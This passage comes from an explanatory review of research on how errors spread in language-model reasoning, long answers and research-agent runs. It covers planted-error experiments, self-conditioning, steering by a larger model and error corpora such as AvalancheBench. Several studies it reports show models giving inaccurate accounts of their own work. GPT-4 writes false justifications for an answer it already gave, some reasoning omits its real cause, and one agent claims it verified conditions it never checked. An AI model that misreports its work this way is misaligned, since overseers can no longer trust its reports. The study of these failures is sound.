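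The evidence is weaker for ChatGPT on prime numbers, where it recognized only 37 percent of its false factorizations. Nearly every claim in the second session was false, so a model that tended to answer no would have scored well even if it couldn't tell true claims from false ones. Testing the models on true claims too would have shown whether this was happening.

When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the questions, so that the models reasoned before answering, GPT-4's error rate fell from 83 to 4 percent and ChatGPT's from 60 to 9 percent. The models no longer had to justify a guess, but they could still make a mistake in their reasoning and build on it. In one flight problem, ChatGPT wrote that three flights left a city when there were only two, listed a third that did not exist, and then chose it to continue the route. GPT-4 still gave 58 wrong answers, and 55 of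 them contained a false claim that it could identify as false when asked about it separately.

### Wrong totals in the history

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, planted errors in a much simpler task. They gave a model a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn they named one word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total and report the result. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Models were almost perfect when they had only to look up numbers or only to add them.

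If a model has the same chance $p$ of getting each turn right, and never repairs a mistake, its chance of completing $t$ turns without an error is:

$$P(\text{no error in } t \text{ turns})=p^t$$

With $p=0.99$, a model would have an 86 percent chance of completing 15 turns and fall below 50 percent at turn 69. In the experiment, nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn, yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 percent within 15 turns. A constant $p$ of about 0.95 could produce a drop that steep, but no constant $p$ can explain why accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on.

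Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. The falling accuracy therefore means that the models were making new mistakes more often, not just carrying old ones forward.

Accuracy could have fallen over the turns because the text grew longer or because it contained mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones that had a chosen error rate, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as they raised the share of wrong answers, an effect they call *self-conditioning*.

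Larger models were better at handling long histories, but not at handling errors in them. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, including Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but they too became less accurate as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this comes from a generally useful ability to learn a task from examples in the input. A history of wrong totals gives models examples of adding incorrectly, and larger models tend to be better at picking up such patterns.

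A single planted error can also spread without causing any new mistakes. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B process a long series of records and number each one. Left alone, the model made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. When Serval added 10 to one number in the model's history at about step 100, the model kept counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When Serval put the true count before each later message, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps.

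In Serval's runs, the later numbers are inherited errors, so an auditor who finds the first wrong one can correct the rest by subtracting 10. In the running-sum task, correcting the first wrong total would leave the later mistakes in place, because each is an original error that the first mistake made more likely but did not entail.

### Why thinking models were not affected

Sinha and colleagues also tested Qwen3 models in thinking mode. *Thinking models*, also called reasoning models, have had extra training to write out long reasoning before they answer. The Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same whatever the error rate in the history, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

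There are two likely reasons. First, the models were trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, which may have weakened their tendency to continue a text in the same vein. Second, the software deleted the reasoning from earlier turns and kept only the totals, which had little influence because the models' new reasoning did not refer back to them. Deleting text also helped Gemma3-12B, which was not in thinking mode. It could continue the task for longer when Sinha and colleagues let it see only the most recent turns.

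Gemma3 models prompted to reason step by step still did worse as the planted mistakes in their earlier reasoning increased. These models lacked the special training and also kept their old reasoning, so the result doesn't show which matters more. Asking models to recheck the total on every turn helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the extra text soon filled the space available to them. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved, and they sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while rechecking.

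### Errors planted inside the reasoning

Thinking models did much worse when the planted text was part of their own reasoning. Yang, Lee and colleagues tested this in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025), mainly on DeepSeek's R1-Distill models, which learned to reason by imitating the larger model R1. They gave the models questions in mathematics, science and programming, and began the models' reasoning with one of four kinds of text: empty rambling, reasoning about an unrelated question, reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question, or a wrong solution to the right question. They left the reasoning unfinished so that the models could change course.

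Accuracy fell with all four kinds of text, and in the worst case the model lost 92 percent of its normal accuracy. Yang and colleagues also asked the models separately whether each text was helpful. The large models were nearly perfect at recognizing reasoning about an unrelated question, but they usually followed the same text when it appeared in their own reasoning. This resembles the 2023 result, in which GPT-4 wrote claims that it could reject in a new session. The explanation is less clear for wrong solutions, the kind of text closest to a false claim in a report. The models were poor at recognizing wrong solutions when asked, so they may have followed them partly because they could not identify the errors.

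Larger models were not more robust to the inserted text. When it was only the opening of unrelated reasoning, the smallest model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest. Yang and colleagues read 30 of the largest model's failures and found that it had continued with the unrelated problem in 28. It had stopped to reconsider in 29 of the 30, but it checked only its latest steps, never whether it was working on the right question.

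They then tried to get the models to recover from the planted text. Telling the models to look for mistakes had almost no effect. Ending the planted text with "But wait, let me think again" raised accuracy by 15 to 34 percentage points when that text was a wrong solution or full-length reasoning about an altered question. The models still reached at most about half their normal accuracy in these cases.

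These results are compatible with those of Sinha and colleagues because the errors were in different places. In the running-sum task, the wrong totals came from earlier turns, and the model began fresh reasoning after them. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the model was continuing reasoning that was already faulty. Thinking seems to help a model recover from a wrong answer in its history but not from a wrong line of thought that it is still following. The placement of the error is probably the main explanation, but the two studies also used different models and tasks, and Yang and colleagues often planted a whole wrong solution instead of a single wrong number. Neither study tested both placements on the same model.

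The running-sum task also made it easy to start afresh, because the word list and all the earlier requests were still in the text. A research agent may have discarded the document its notes came from. If those notes wrongly date the bridge deck to 1988, reasoning afresh won't produce the right date, and the agent would have to open the document again.

### Whether early or late errors do more harm

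Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) reported in *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* that later errors did more harm than early ones, even though more of the text can depend on an early error. They took Qwen2.5-7B's correct solutions to school mathematics problems, changed a number or reversed an operation (such as plus to minus) in one step, and had the model continue from there.

| Steps in the solution | Step with the error | Kind of error | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
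|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | Number | 14.64 |
| 4 | 3 | Number | 29.56 |
| 4 | 4 | Number | 51.69 |
| 2 | 2 | Operation | 43.97 |
| 3 | 2 | Operation | 17.91 |
| 3 | 3 | Operation | 56.78 |

They attribute this to growing commitment, with the model becoming less likely to revise its work as it nears the end. The table suggests a simpler explanation. A wrong operation in the second step lowered the score by 44 points when that was the last step, but by only 18 when another step followed. An error in the last step passes almost directly into the answer, and the model has little text left to correct it. The appendix also gives quite different figures for wrong-number errors, with losses of 59.92, 60.47 and 61.70 points at steps 2, 3 and 4. If those figures are right, position hardly mattered for that kind of error.

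The figures in the table don't show which errors have more dependents, because they only measure how often the final answer was wrong. To compare dependents, researchers would have to count how many later steps became wrong. Suppose each step in a four-step solution relies on the one before. An error in step 2 then has two dependents and an error in step 4 has none, yet the error in step 4 is more likely to ruin the answer. Similarly, a fault in the step to C10 in the bridge report would ruin the recommendation without affecting any other claim. This gives an auditor another reason to count each claim among its own dependents when deciding what to check first.

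Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found that early errors did more harm than later ones. Errors planted a quarter of the way through a solution led to a wrong answer 33.5 percent of the time, compared with 27.4 percent at the halfway point and 22.5 percent at three-quarters. They did not test the last step separately, where Zhang, Wu and colleagues found the greatest loss. They also included harder problems, and difficulty mattered much more than position.

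### Bypass, self-correction and propagation

Jia and Mu started with questions that Gemma-2-9B, a model from Google, had answered correctly in at least three steps. They changed one step, cut off everything after it and let the model continue, which gave them 21,238 continuations. In one example, a shopper with five apples buys three more, and the planted step says that she buys seven and now has 12. Jia and Mu sorted the continuations into three groups:

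- In a *bypass*, the model ignores the planted step and continues with the right total of eight.
- In a *self-correction*, it points out that the problem says three apples, not seven.
- In *error propagation*, it continues with 12 and gets a wrong answer.

Propagation was rare on school mathematics and common on hard puzzles. Jia and Mu then repeated the experiment with two other models.

| | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | Hard reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench Hard) |
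|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B: normal accuracy | 86.5% | 74.8% | 57.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B: propagation | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B: propagation | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B: propagation | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

The first comparison was not quite fair, because it used wrong numbers in the school mathematics and misleading statements in the other two sets. Follow-up tests on Gemma added the missing combinations. Misleading statements in school mathematics led to wrong answers only 6.5 percent of the time. Wrong numbers in a hard arithmetic task did so 64.5 percent of the time, about 16 times the rate for wrong numbers in school mathematics. The size of the numerical error hardly mattered, since adding 1 to a number did about as much harm as doubling it.

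The likely reason is that a model can work out the answer to an easy problem from the question alone, without using its written steps. On a hard problem it relies on what it has written, so it is more likely to follow a false step. Most of the reports people ask research agents to write are closer to hard problems, which suggests that early errors may often spread through them, though Jia and Mu did not test any reports.

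Their labels for bypass and self-correction are not reliable. A language model assigned them, and the share of non-propagating cases it labeled as bypass ranged from 4 to 89 percent depending on the instructions Jia and Mu gave it. Propagation was easier to judge because it required a wrong final answer, but the automatic scoring overstated it on the puzzles. When two people checked a random sample, the propagation rate on the puzzles was 24 percent, compared with 44 percent under the original labels. The ranking of the tasks did not change, with 15 percent on the exam questions and none on the school mathematics, but this sample had only 60 continuations.

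Some planted steps stated a wrong final answer, such as "The answer is clearly B". A model that accepts such a step copies a conclusion instead of reasoning from a false premise, so the propagation rates for exam questions and puzzles include both behaviors.

### Stated reasons and actual causes

In a bypass, the conclusion seems to rest on a premise in the text, but the model would have written the same conclusion without it. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use a chart to explain how the model reached its conclusion. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted a false sum, such as 3 + 4 = 6, in the reasoning of several thinking models. In one example of a bypass, R1-Distill-32B never corrected the sum and ended its reasoning with an answer of $20, but then gave the user the right answer, $18.

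On school mathematics, the R1-Distill models gave the right answer after wrong and uncorrected reasoning in 55 to 78 percent of cases, and openly corrected the mistake in fewer than 6 percent. The same happened with newly written problems, so the models were probably not just remembering published answers. Phan and colleagues conclude that the models can detect an error without mentioning it. Qwen3-4B openly corrected itself much more often, in 43 percent of cases on school mathematics and 82 percent on harder problems.

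A model's written reasoning can also omit the cause of an error, as when GPT-4 wrote false factors to fit an answer it had already given. Jia and Mu cite an earlier study in which reasoning models that relied on a hint in the question mentioned the hint less than 20 percent of the time. In self-conditioning, wrong totals make a model more likely to add incorrectly on the next turn, but no model gives its earlier mistakes as a reason for a new one.

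In the bridge report, the model might have recommended a new deck whatever date it had written in C2. For example, the council may have hinted in its question that it wanted a new deck, or most bridge reports in the training data may recommend replacement. The chart would look the same whether or not the date affected the recommendation.

The chart would still serve its main purpose. The council needs to know what grounds remain for C10 once C2 has failed, and that depends on what the report says, not on how the model came to say it. The chart is less useful to a developer who wants to stop the model from repeating the mistake, or to anyone who expects a new date to change the recommendation. They need an experiment, such as replacing 1988 with 2011, deleting everything after C2, and letting the model finish the report 20 times. If the model still recommended replacement nearly every time,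 the date probably did not lead to the recommendation, though C4, C6 and C7 would still have no support in the original report.

If the recommendation changed, the date influenced it, but perhaps not through the steps on the chart. To test the arrow from C4 to C6, an auditor would have to change C4 separately.

Self-conditioning also gives an auditor a reason to check claims that don't depend on the false one. If one invented date makes further inventions more likely, as the clustering of unprompted errors also suggests, C5 and C8 are worth checking earlier than they otherwise would be, even though they don't rely on C2.

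### How planted errors differ from natural ones

Planted errors show what a model does after a mistake but not how often it makes one. They may also mislead about how well a model recovers, because natural mistakes are more likely on questions the model finds hard. Jia and Mu used only questions the model had already answered correctly, and Zhang, Wu and colleagues also began with correct solutions.

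Phan and colleagues found that when the R1-Distill models reached a wrong conclusion in their own reasoning, without any planted error, they rarely went on to give the right answer. The highest figure was 1.9 percent of all questions, for the 8-billion-parameter model on school mathematics. That model's reasoning was wrong on 17.5 percent of the questions, so it recovered in about 11 percent of those cases. After planted errors in the same kind of problem, though, the models recovered more than half the time.

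Planted errors can also make recovery look harder than it is. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) describes seven ways to alter a model's reasoning partway through, and reports that a change of style can impair recovery even when it introduces no factual error. Some of the harm that Yang and colleagues measured may therefore have come from unfamiliar text rather than false content.

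Experiments can avoid inserting text the model didn't write by using its own mistakes. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) cut a model's wrong answers off at points between 10 and 90 percent of their length and had the same model continue from each point 32 times. This is closer to ordinary use, but the first tenth of a wrong answer may not contain an error yet. Yang and colleagues decided against studying natural mistakes because it is hard to define exactly where reasoning goes wrong.

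Estimates of natural recovery also depend on what counts as a mistake. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) counts every failure its method detects during the reasoning, including those the model later repairs. After such failures, models still reached the right answer about 46 percent of the time on MathVista, a set of math problems with pictures, and the rate varied sharply between tasks. Phan and colleagues counted only reasoning that was still wrong when it ended, so their much lower figure excludes mistakes the model had already repaired.

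None of these experiments used a long research report. Most used short problems with one correct answer, which are easy to score but leave out sources, conflicting evidence and partly right conclusions. Sinha and colleagues also examined failed runs by agents that searched the web, shopped online or did household tasks in a simulation. They estimated that 20 to 48 percent of the failures, depending on the task, resembled self-conditioning. They based this estimate on reading descriptions of the runs and did not change the histories, so they could not show that earlier mistakes caused later ones.

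Most of the models tested are now old. The 2023 versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4 are several generations behind, and even the studies published in 2026 mostly used small models from 2024 and 2025. Yang and colleagues could not test the leading thinking models of the time, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because the companies did not give users access to the reasoning. The finding that thinking models ignore wrong answers in their history comes only from Qwen3 models. The finding that they struggle to escape wrong reasoning comes from models with at most 70 billion parameters, and it may not apply equally to models trained differently, as Qwen3-4B's frequent corrections suggest.

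## Errors in answers and research runs left to themselves

Researchers have to examine ordinary output to learn how often models make mistakes on their own and how much later work depends on those mistakes. Four recent studies did this, one with long factual answers, two with research agents, and one with agents that analyze company data. Their figures for how far errors spread range from a fraction of 1 percent to more than a quarter, mostly because the studies count different things.

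### Claims near the end of an answer

Chakrabarti collected long factual answers from 11 open models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Six belong to the Qwen3 family, three to Llama 3 and two to OLMo 3. The questions covered 64 biographies from the FActScore set, 401 varied topics from LongFact++, and 48 subjects from WildHallucinations that real users had raised with chatbots. Claude split each answer into claims and looked for evidence on each one, using a fixed collection of web pages for WildHallucinations and web searches for the other two sets.

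Claims became less reliable as the answers went on. The decline was significant in 30 of the 33 combinations of model and question set, under a statistical model that allowed each answer its own overall level of difficulty. Chakrabarti concludes that "bigger language models are less reliable", because the share of unsupported claims rose more steeply in larger models, relative to its starting rate. The LongFact++ results for Qwen3 below are an example. The end rates come from applying each model's relative rise to its starting rate.

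| Qwen3 model | Unsupported at the start | Unsupported at the end | Rise in percentage points | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 63.0% | 71.8% | 8.8 | 14% |
| 1.7B | 38.3% | 56.9% | 18.6 | 49% |
| 4B | 26.5% | 49.4% | 22.9 | 87% |
| 8B | 21.2% | 41.7% | 20.5 | 97% |
| 14B | 18.7% | 34.1% | 15.4 | 82% |
| 32B | 11.1% | 28.1% | 17.0 | 153% |

The largest model has by far the steepest relative rise in unsupported claims, but it is still the most reliable at the end. Its last claims are less than half as likely to be unsupported as the smallest model's, and they are more reliable than the 1.7B model's first claims. The 4B model has the largest rise in percentage points. On this question set, the larger Llama and OLMo models are also more reliable at the end than the smaller ones.

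The paper's most striking figure, a 39-fold growth in this decline, comes from the biographies. The rate of unsupported claims there rose by a relative 5.8 percent for Qwen3-1.7B and 229.6 percent for Qwen3-32B. But about 90 percent of the smaller model's claims were unsupported from the start, so its rate could rise by at most about 11 percent in relative terms, and the comparison partly measures how much room each model had to get worse.

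Some of the other results show that a larger model is not always better. By the same calculation, about 85 percent of claims at the end of Qwen3-32B's WildHallucinations answers were unsupported, compared with 70 percent for Qwen3-14B. On the biographies, the figures were 45 and 36 percent. These question sets were small and the estimates are rough, so they are weak evidence that the 32B model is worse.

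It is safer to conclude that the accuracy of an answer's opening poorly predicts the accuracy of the rest, especially with a large model. Someone who checked only the first few claims from Qwen3-32B on LongFact++ would underestimate its error rate at the end by more than half.

The decline does not show that early errors caused later ones, because the facts at the start of a biography may be easier, as Min and colleagues had already suggested. Chakrabarti's statistical model adjusts for the difficulty of a whole answer, but not for the order in which easy and hard facts appear. When the WildHallucinations subjects were split by whether they had a Wikipedia page, the decline was significant in 10 of 11 models for subjects with a page and in six of 11 for those without. Obscure subjects therefore do not fully explain the decline, but obscure details about a famous subject might also tend to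 come late.

### Unsupported claims that follow one another

The ratio of 1.08 to 1.71 from the same study comes closer to measuring spread, because it compares neighboring claims. It comes from four Qwen3 models answering LongFact++ questions:

| Qwen3 model | Unsupported after a supported claim | Unsupported after an unsupported claim | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 74% | 80% | 1.08 |
| 1.7B | 48% | 68% | 1.40 |
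| 4B | 39% | 60% | 1.54 |
| 8B | 29% | 50% | 1.71 |

As with the decline over an answer, the ratio makes larger models look worse than they are. The 8B model is much less likely than the 0.6B model to follow one unsupported claim with another. From 1.7B upward, the rate of unsupported claims is 20 or 21 percentage points higher after an unsupported claim than after a supported one. The ratio keeps rising with model size because the rate after a supported claim falls.

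These figures cover only answers that contain both supported and unsupported claims. That restriction cut the ratio for the 8B model from 2.85 to 1.71, so much of the original clustering came from differences between answers. Some of those differences probably remain, because a mixed answer can be mostly right or mostly wrong. Suppose 15 percent of claims are unsupported in half of the answers and 59 percent in the other half, and no claim has any influence on the next. With answers of equal length, the two rates would be:

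$$P(\text{unsupported after unsupported})=\frac{0.15^2+0.59^2}{0.15+0.59}=0.50$$

$$P(\text{unsupported after supported})=\frac{0.15\times0.85+0.59\times0.41}{0.85+0.41}=0.29$$

These match the 8B model's figures, even though no error in this invented example has spread. In the model's real answers, earlier errors may well cause some of the clustering, but the ratio alone can't show how much. A better test would shuffle the order of the claims within each answer and count again. If errors clustered more in the original order than in the shuffled one, differences between answers could not fully explain the clustering, though difficult passages within an answer still could.

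The clustering persisted in a smaller test of 32 questions where the models always picked the most probable token, so it is not a side effect of random word choice.

A claim also need not depend on the claims next to it, and it may depend on ones farther away. Of the four arrows that carry the false date through the bridge report, only the one from C6 to C7 joins neighboring claims, so counting neighboring claims would miss the other three.

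### Steering a model where a larger one disagrees

Chakrabarti also tried to reduce the later errors by changing the way models choose tokens. While a model wrote an answer, a larger model from the same family read the text and calculated its own probabilities for the next token. For each candidate token $x$, the disagreement between the writing model $M$ and the larger model $O$ is:

$$\delta(x)=\log p_M(x)-\log p_O(x)$$

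The average of $\delta$ over the writing model's candidates, $\mu$, measures how far apart the two models are overall. The variance of $\delta$, which Chakrabarti calls risk, measures how much their disagreement varies between candidates. Suppose the model writing the bridge report gives 1988 and 2011 equal probability, while the larger model gives 2011 a probability of 90 percent. The variance is then high, and whether the report starts with a false date depends on chance.

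The software stepped in when the larger model favored a token to which the writing model gave an unusually low probability. For two tokens at a time, it replaced the writing model's probabilities with new ones:

$$q(x)\propto p_M(x)\,e^{-\lambda(\delta(x)-\mu)^2+\nu\delta(x)}$$

The term with $\lambda$ makes a token less likely if the disagreement about it is far above or below average. The term with $\nu$ keeps the average disagreement where it was. This was meant to prevent the larger model from supplying its own answer, so the method also suppresses some tokens to which the larger model gives a higher probability than the writing model does.

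The share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell in all six models tested. The smallest relative reduction was 35 percent, in OLMo-3-7B (from 60.6 to 39.4 percent of claims), and the largest was 74 percent, in Llama-3.2-3B (from 45.7 to 11.9 percent). The answers stayed the same length and contained nearly as many claims, so the models did not improve by saying less. Increasing the variance did not bring the same benefit in the Qwen3 and OLMo models, which suggests that the improvement did not come from merely disturbing the text.

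The size of the effect is uncertain. The tests used only about 20 answers from each Qwen3 and OLMo model, and Chakrabarti picked the best of several settings for each model after seeing the results. Chakrabarti calls the reductions a ceiling for this reason, and because the method needs the larger model at every step. Anyone who can run the larger model could ask it to write the answer instead.

The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the first false claim. The software acted on 16 to 48 of the roughly 256 tokens in a typical answer, wherever the disagreement was large enough. It may have prevented new mistakes as well as stopped earlier ones from spreading. The results show that choices at these points affect how many later claims are unsupported, but they don't show whether a false claim causes the effect.

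A second test came closer to this question. The software steered the model only on the words between two consecutive unsupported claims, which prevented 21 to 60 percent of the second unsupported claims. But the test used only cases where the second claim had been unsupported, so any change to the text could only help. For Qwen3-8B, the method prevented 33 or 39 percent, depending on the setting. In the larger count of neighboring claims, the same model followed an unsupported claim with a supported one half the time without steering. The cases in this test may have been harder, but a fair comparison would also have let the model rewrite the same passage without steering.

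### Why the model's uncertainty fades

After the first unsupported claim begins, the variance of the model's disagreement with the larger model takes three to five tokens to halve, while the model's own uncertainty halves in less than one. Chakrabarti attributes this difference to how quickly fluent text becomes easy to continue, whatever its content. After "The town last replaced the deck in", a model may give several years similar probabilities. Once it has written "1988", the full stop and the next few words are easy to predict. The larger model may still give the date a low probability, but the writing model has no access to that estimate.

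This could be a problem for methods that use a model's own uncertainty to find errors. One of them, *semantic entropy*, measures how much a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning. Chakrabarti compared each unsupported claim with 25 other answers from the same model and sorted the answers by whether they supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither. The more evenly they were divided among the three groups, the higher the score. Unsupported claims that directly followed another scored 28 to 34 percent lower than those that began a run. They were also nearly four times as common (10,900 compared with 2,858).

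A simpler reason for the lower scores may be that later claims concern details that few other answers include. The 25 other answers were written from the beginning, so they did not contain the first error and may never have mentioned the later claim's subject. If none of the 25 supports or contradicts a claim, its score is zero, the same as if they all agreed with it.

Whatever the reason, a warning that is strongest at the first unsupported claim helps an auditor find the original error. But the lack of a warning at C6 or C7 does not show that those claims are sound, so an auditor who has found C2 this way still needs the dependency graph to find the other errors.

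All of these models answered from memory, with their thinking modes turned off. A research agent can look things up, so it has chances to correct an early mistake, but the mistake can also influence what it looks up.

### Actions built on invented claims

A research agent that has wrongly dated the bridge deck to 1988 might search for the cost of replacing a deck of that age and never look for more recent work on it. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, looked for such actions by six agents from Google (Gemini), OpenAI, Perplexity, Qwen, Grok and Salesforce. They used 100 difficult queries, which they call DeepHalluBench. They chose 75 from about 320 candidates because two other agents had produced the most errors on them, and created the other 25 by changing a detail in an answerable question so that it had no answer. The error rates therefore describe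 hard cases rather than typical use.

The researchers reconstructed each run from what the agent's web page showed and split it into claims and planned actions. A program then compared the claims with the documents the agent had retrieved. Depending on the agent, 10 to 15 percent of claims had no support in those documents, and another 7 to 21 percent cited a document that did not support them.

Zhan and colleagues used a language model to detect propagation. For each planned action, the model read the user's query, the earlier actions and the most relevant earlier claims, then judged whether the action made sense and which earlier claim, if any, it built on. They counted an action as propagation if it was reasonable in itself but built on an invented claim. The rate ranged from 0.2 percent of actions for Perplexity to 1.8 percent for Qwen. They could not measure it for Grok, which does not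 show its plans.

These rates are low partly because they count only actions. They would miss every inherited error in the bridge report, since C4, C6, C7 and C10 are all claims. A sample of runs that people checked had about 155 actions each, so even a rate of 1 percent would mean one or two misdirected actions per run, and a single misdirected search can be enough to send a run the wrong way.

Zhan and colleagues nevertheless call propagation one of the main reasons these agents fail. They base this on a second analysis, which covered only Gemini, OpenAI and Salesforce. For each run, they drew a graph of the errors. An arrow connects two faulty claims if a program classifies the earlier one as entailing the later one. Other arrows run from invented claims to the actions based on them. For Gemini and OpenAI, more than 57 percent of the errors that started a chain came in the first third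 of the run, which the researchers describe as a "domino effect".

The figure is less telling than it seems. It says where the chains began, not how many errors belonged to one. Chains also tend to begin early whatever causes them, because the start of a chain has to come before the rest. If two errors fall at random points in a run, the chance that the earlier one is in the first third is:

$$1-\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2=\tfrac{5}{9}\approx 56\%$$

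A figure just above 57 percent is close to what chance would produce, though this benchmark is rough because real errors are not spread evenly and some chains have more than two.

Entailment is also an imperfect test of dependence. A claim entails its own repetition, so an invented date that appears in an agent's notes and again in its report would count as a chain. The test would also miss many real dependencies. For example, C2 does not entail C4 without C3, the rule about how long decks last. An arrow between single claims cannot represent linked premises like these.

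For the 50 queries that called for a single definite answer, a language model also looked in each failed run for the earliest error that led to the wrong answer. For most agents, this was usually an invented claim in an intermediate summary. This fits the idea that claims invented early in a run do lasting harm, but the model was told that the final answer was wrong and asked to trace the cause, so it was likely to blame some earlier error. Nobody reran the agents with the claim corrected.

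Two annotators checked the method on 20 runs containing about 8,800 claims and actions. Among other things, they checked whether the flagged items depended on the claims named as their source. They found problems in 71 percent of the items they reviewed in the first round, and in about 4 percent after two rounds of changes to the instructions. But the researchers seem to have used the same 20 runs to improve the method and to judge it, so it may do worse on new ones.

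The study found that agents used much less of what they retrieved late in a run than of what they retrieved earlier, even when the later material was more relevant to the query. This suggests another way for an early error to survive. An agent might find the record of the 2011 replacement but ignore it because the agent had already settled on 1988. A chart of the finished report would show that C2 has no source, but not that the agent had found the correct date.

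### Errors in 2,790 research runs

*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* describes a much larger collection, with 2,790 runs. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each attempted 465 tasks with each of two agent programs. The collection is also the source of TELBench, a test for programs such as DRIFT that look for errors in research runs. The researchers divided each run into *spans*, stretches of work with a single immediate aim, such as finding a source or comparing candidates.

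Two language models flagged spans that might contain errors, and two human experts then checked each run. The experts came from a team of seven, each of whom spent more than 300 hours on the work. The experts marked a span if it introduced, relied on, amplified or finalized a mistaken or unsupported judgment that affected the route to the answer. They did not mark failed searches, tentative guesses or mistakes that the agent later corrected.

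By this standard, 67.7 percent of the runs contained at least one error. Errors appeared in 97.3 percent of the runs that ended in a wrong answer and 36.9 percent of those that ended in a right one. These percentages imply that about half of all runs ended in a wrong answer, and that about 500 runs reached the right answer despite a marked error, which a check of the final answers alone would have missed.

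In one of them, the agent had to find the title of an essay by a historian who had given seven talks in 2018 and 2019 on the siege of Leningrad. A helper program reported that the historian Alexis Peri met this condition, although the record shows no searches to support that. The main agent accepted the claim and stated in its final report that it had verified every condition. The title it gave was correct. The claim about the talks may be true, but it is unsupported, and so is the agent's statement that it had verified them.

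A snooker question shows how hard it can be to separate original errors from inherited ones. The agent had to identify a match from details about the players' scores and careers. It settled on the final of the 2021 UK Championship before checking whether that match fitted the details. One condition concerned the year the losing player turned professional, and the agent used the year for Zhao Xintong, who had won. The experts marked both steps as errors. Choosing the wrong match probably made the agent less careful with the later condition, but that choice did not imply that Zhao had lost. The confusion over Zhao is therefore a new original error, of the kind that self-conditioning would produce.

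Because the experts used one label for all errors, the corpus doesn't show what share of them were inherited. The single label also makes the stages of work harder to compare. Only 2.9 percent of search spans contained an error, compared with 60.5 percent of spans in which the agent made a decision and 51.8 percent of those in which it wrote its final answer. But a span also counted as an error if it relied on an earlier mistake, and decisions and final answers rely on almost everything before them, whereas searches usually don't commit the agent to anything. The gap therefore doesn't establish that agents are worse at deciding than at searching, and many of the errors marked at the end may have begun much earlier.

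First errors are more informative, since they cannot be inherited from another marked span. Failed runs had substantially more of them in their earliest and latest parts, while successful runs had far fewer overall. An error near the start can misdirect everything after it, but one near the end has little left to affect, so a run that went wrong only there did not fail because of a long chain of errors. Both patterns seem common, and an overseer who looked only for early mistakes would miss the runs that went wrong late.

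The experts could see the correct answer while they worked, which probably made it easier to find fault with failed runs and may have widened the gap between 97.3 and 36.9 percent. The Senate staff who examined the Iraq estimate tried to guard against the same kind of hindsight.

### Wrong results reused in data analysis

Kłeczek, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AvalancheBench*, come closest to counting inherited errors directly. They invented three businesses (a clothing brand, a travel agency and a software company) and generated reviews, advertisements, support documents and other records for them. Since they had designed the businesses, they knew the right answers. They wrote 58 questions in total and gave an agent all the questions about one business together. The agent decided what to work out first and which results to reuse.

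The researchers analyzed four combinations of model and agent program in detail, with three runs of each. This gave 696 answers, of which 252 scored less than full marks. They used the grading rules to work out which questions properly depended on which others, then traced where each wrong result had come from. The numbers of answers in the table are calculated from the researchers' percentages.

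| Where the fault came from | Answers | Share of failed answers | Share of lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer itself, and no other answer failed by reusing it | 151 | 59.9% | 57.8% |
| The answer itself, and at least one other answer failed by reusing it | 34 | 13.5% | 13.3% |
| A wrong result that the answer properly relied on | 66 | 26.2% | 28.5% |
| A result that the answer should not have used | 1 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

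Each original error that spread therefore spoiled about two other answers. In one run, the agent had to group the travel agency's advertising images by subject. It looked at only one image, wrote a list of 12 general labels and sorted all the images into them. It missed at least two of the six real groups. Four later answers, about the agency's audiences, budget and creative strategy, relied on the agent's groups and also lost points.

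For the travel agency and the software company, however, only 29 to 64 percent of the answers that should have relied on a wrong result failed because of it, depending on the agent. Sometimes this was because the agent did not reuse the wrong result. In one run, it divided the travel agency's visitors into unhelpful groups for one question but built better groups for three later questions, and its answers to all three earned full marks.

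In other cases, the agent reused the result but needed only the part that was right. One question was which common problems at the software company lacked approved documentation. Several runs listed the two real problems and two false ones. The answer to a later question used only the workarounds for the real ones, so it was correct. An auditor who treated the whole list as one claim would have withdrawn the later answer unnecessarily. If the auditor had split the list into four claims, the graph would have shown that the later answer relied only on the two true ones. Smaller claims take more work to chart, but they show more clearly what an error affects.

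Errors that spread also had different causes from those that stayed isolated. Among isolated failures, 63 percent of the lost points came from misunderstanding what the question required, which usually affects only that question. Among errors that spread, 61 percent of the lost points came from poor ways of extracting information from text and images. Often the agent had matched keywords when it needed to understand the content, or had given poor instructions to the program that reads the content. Several questions then relied on the same faulty facts.

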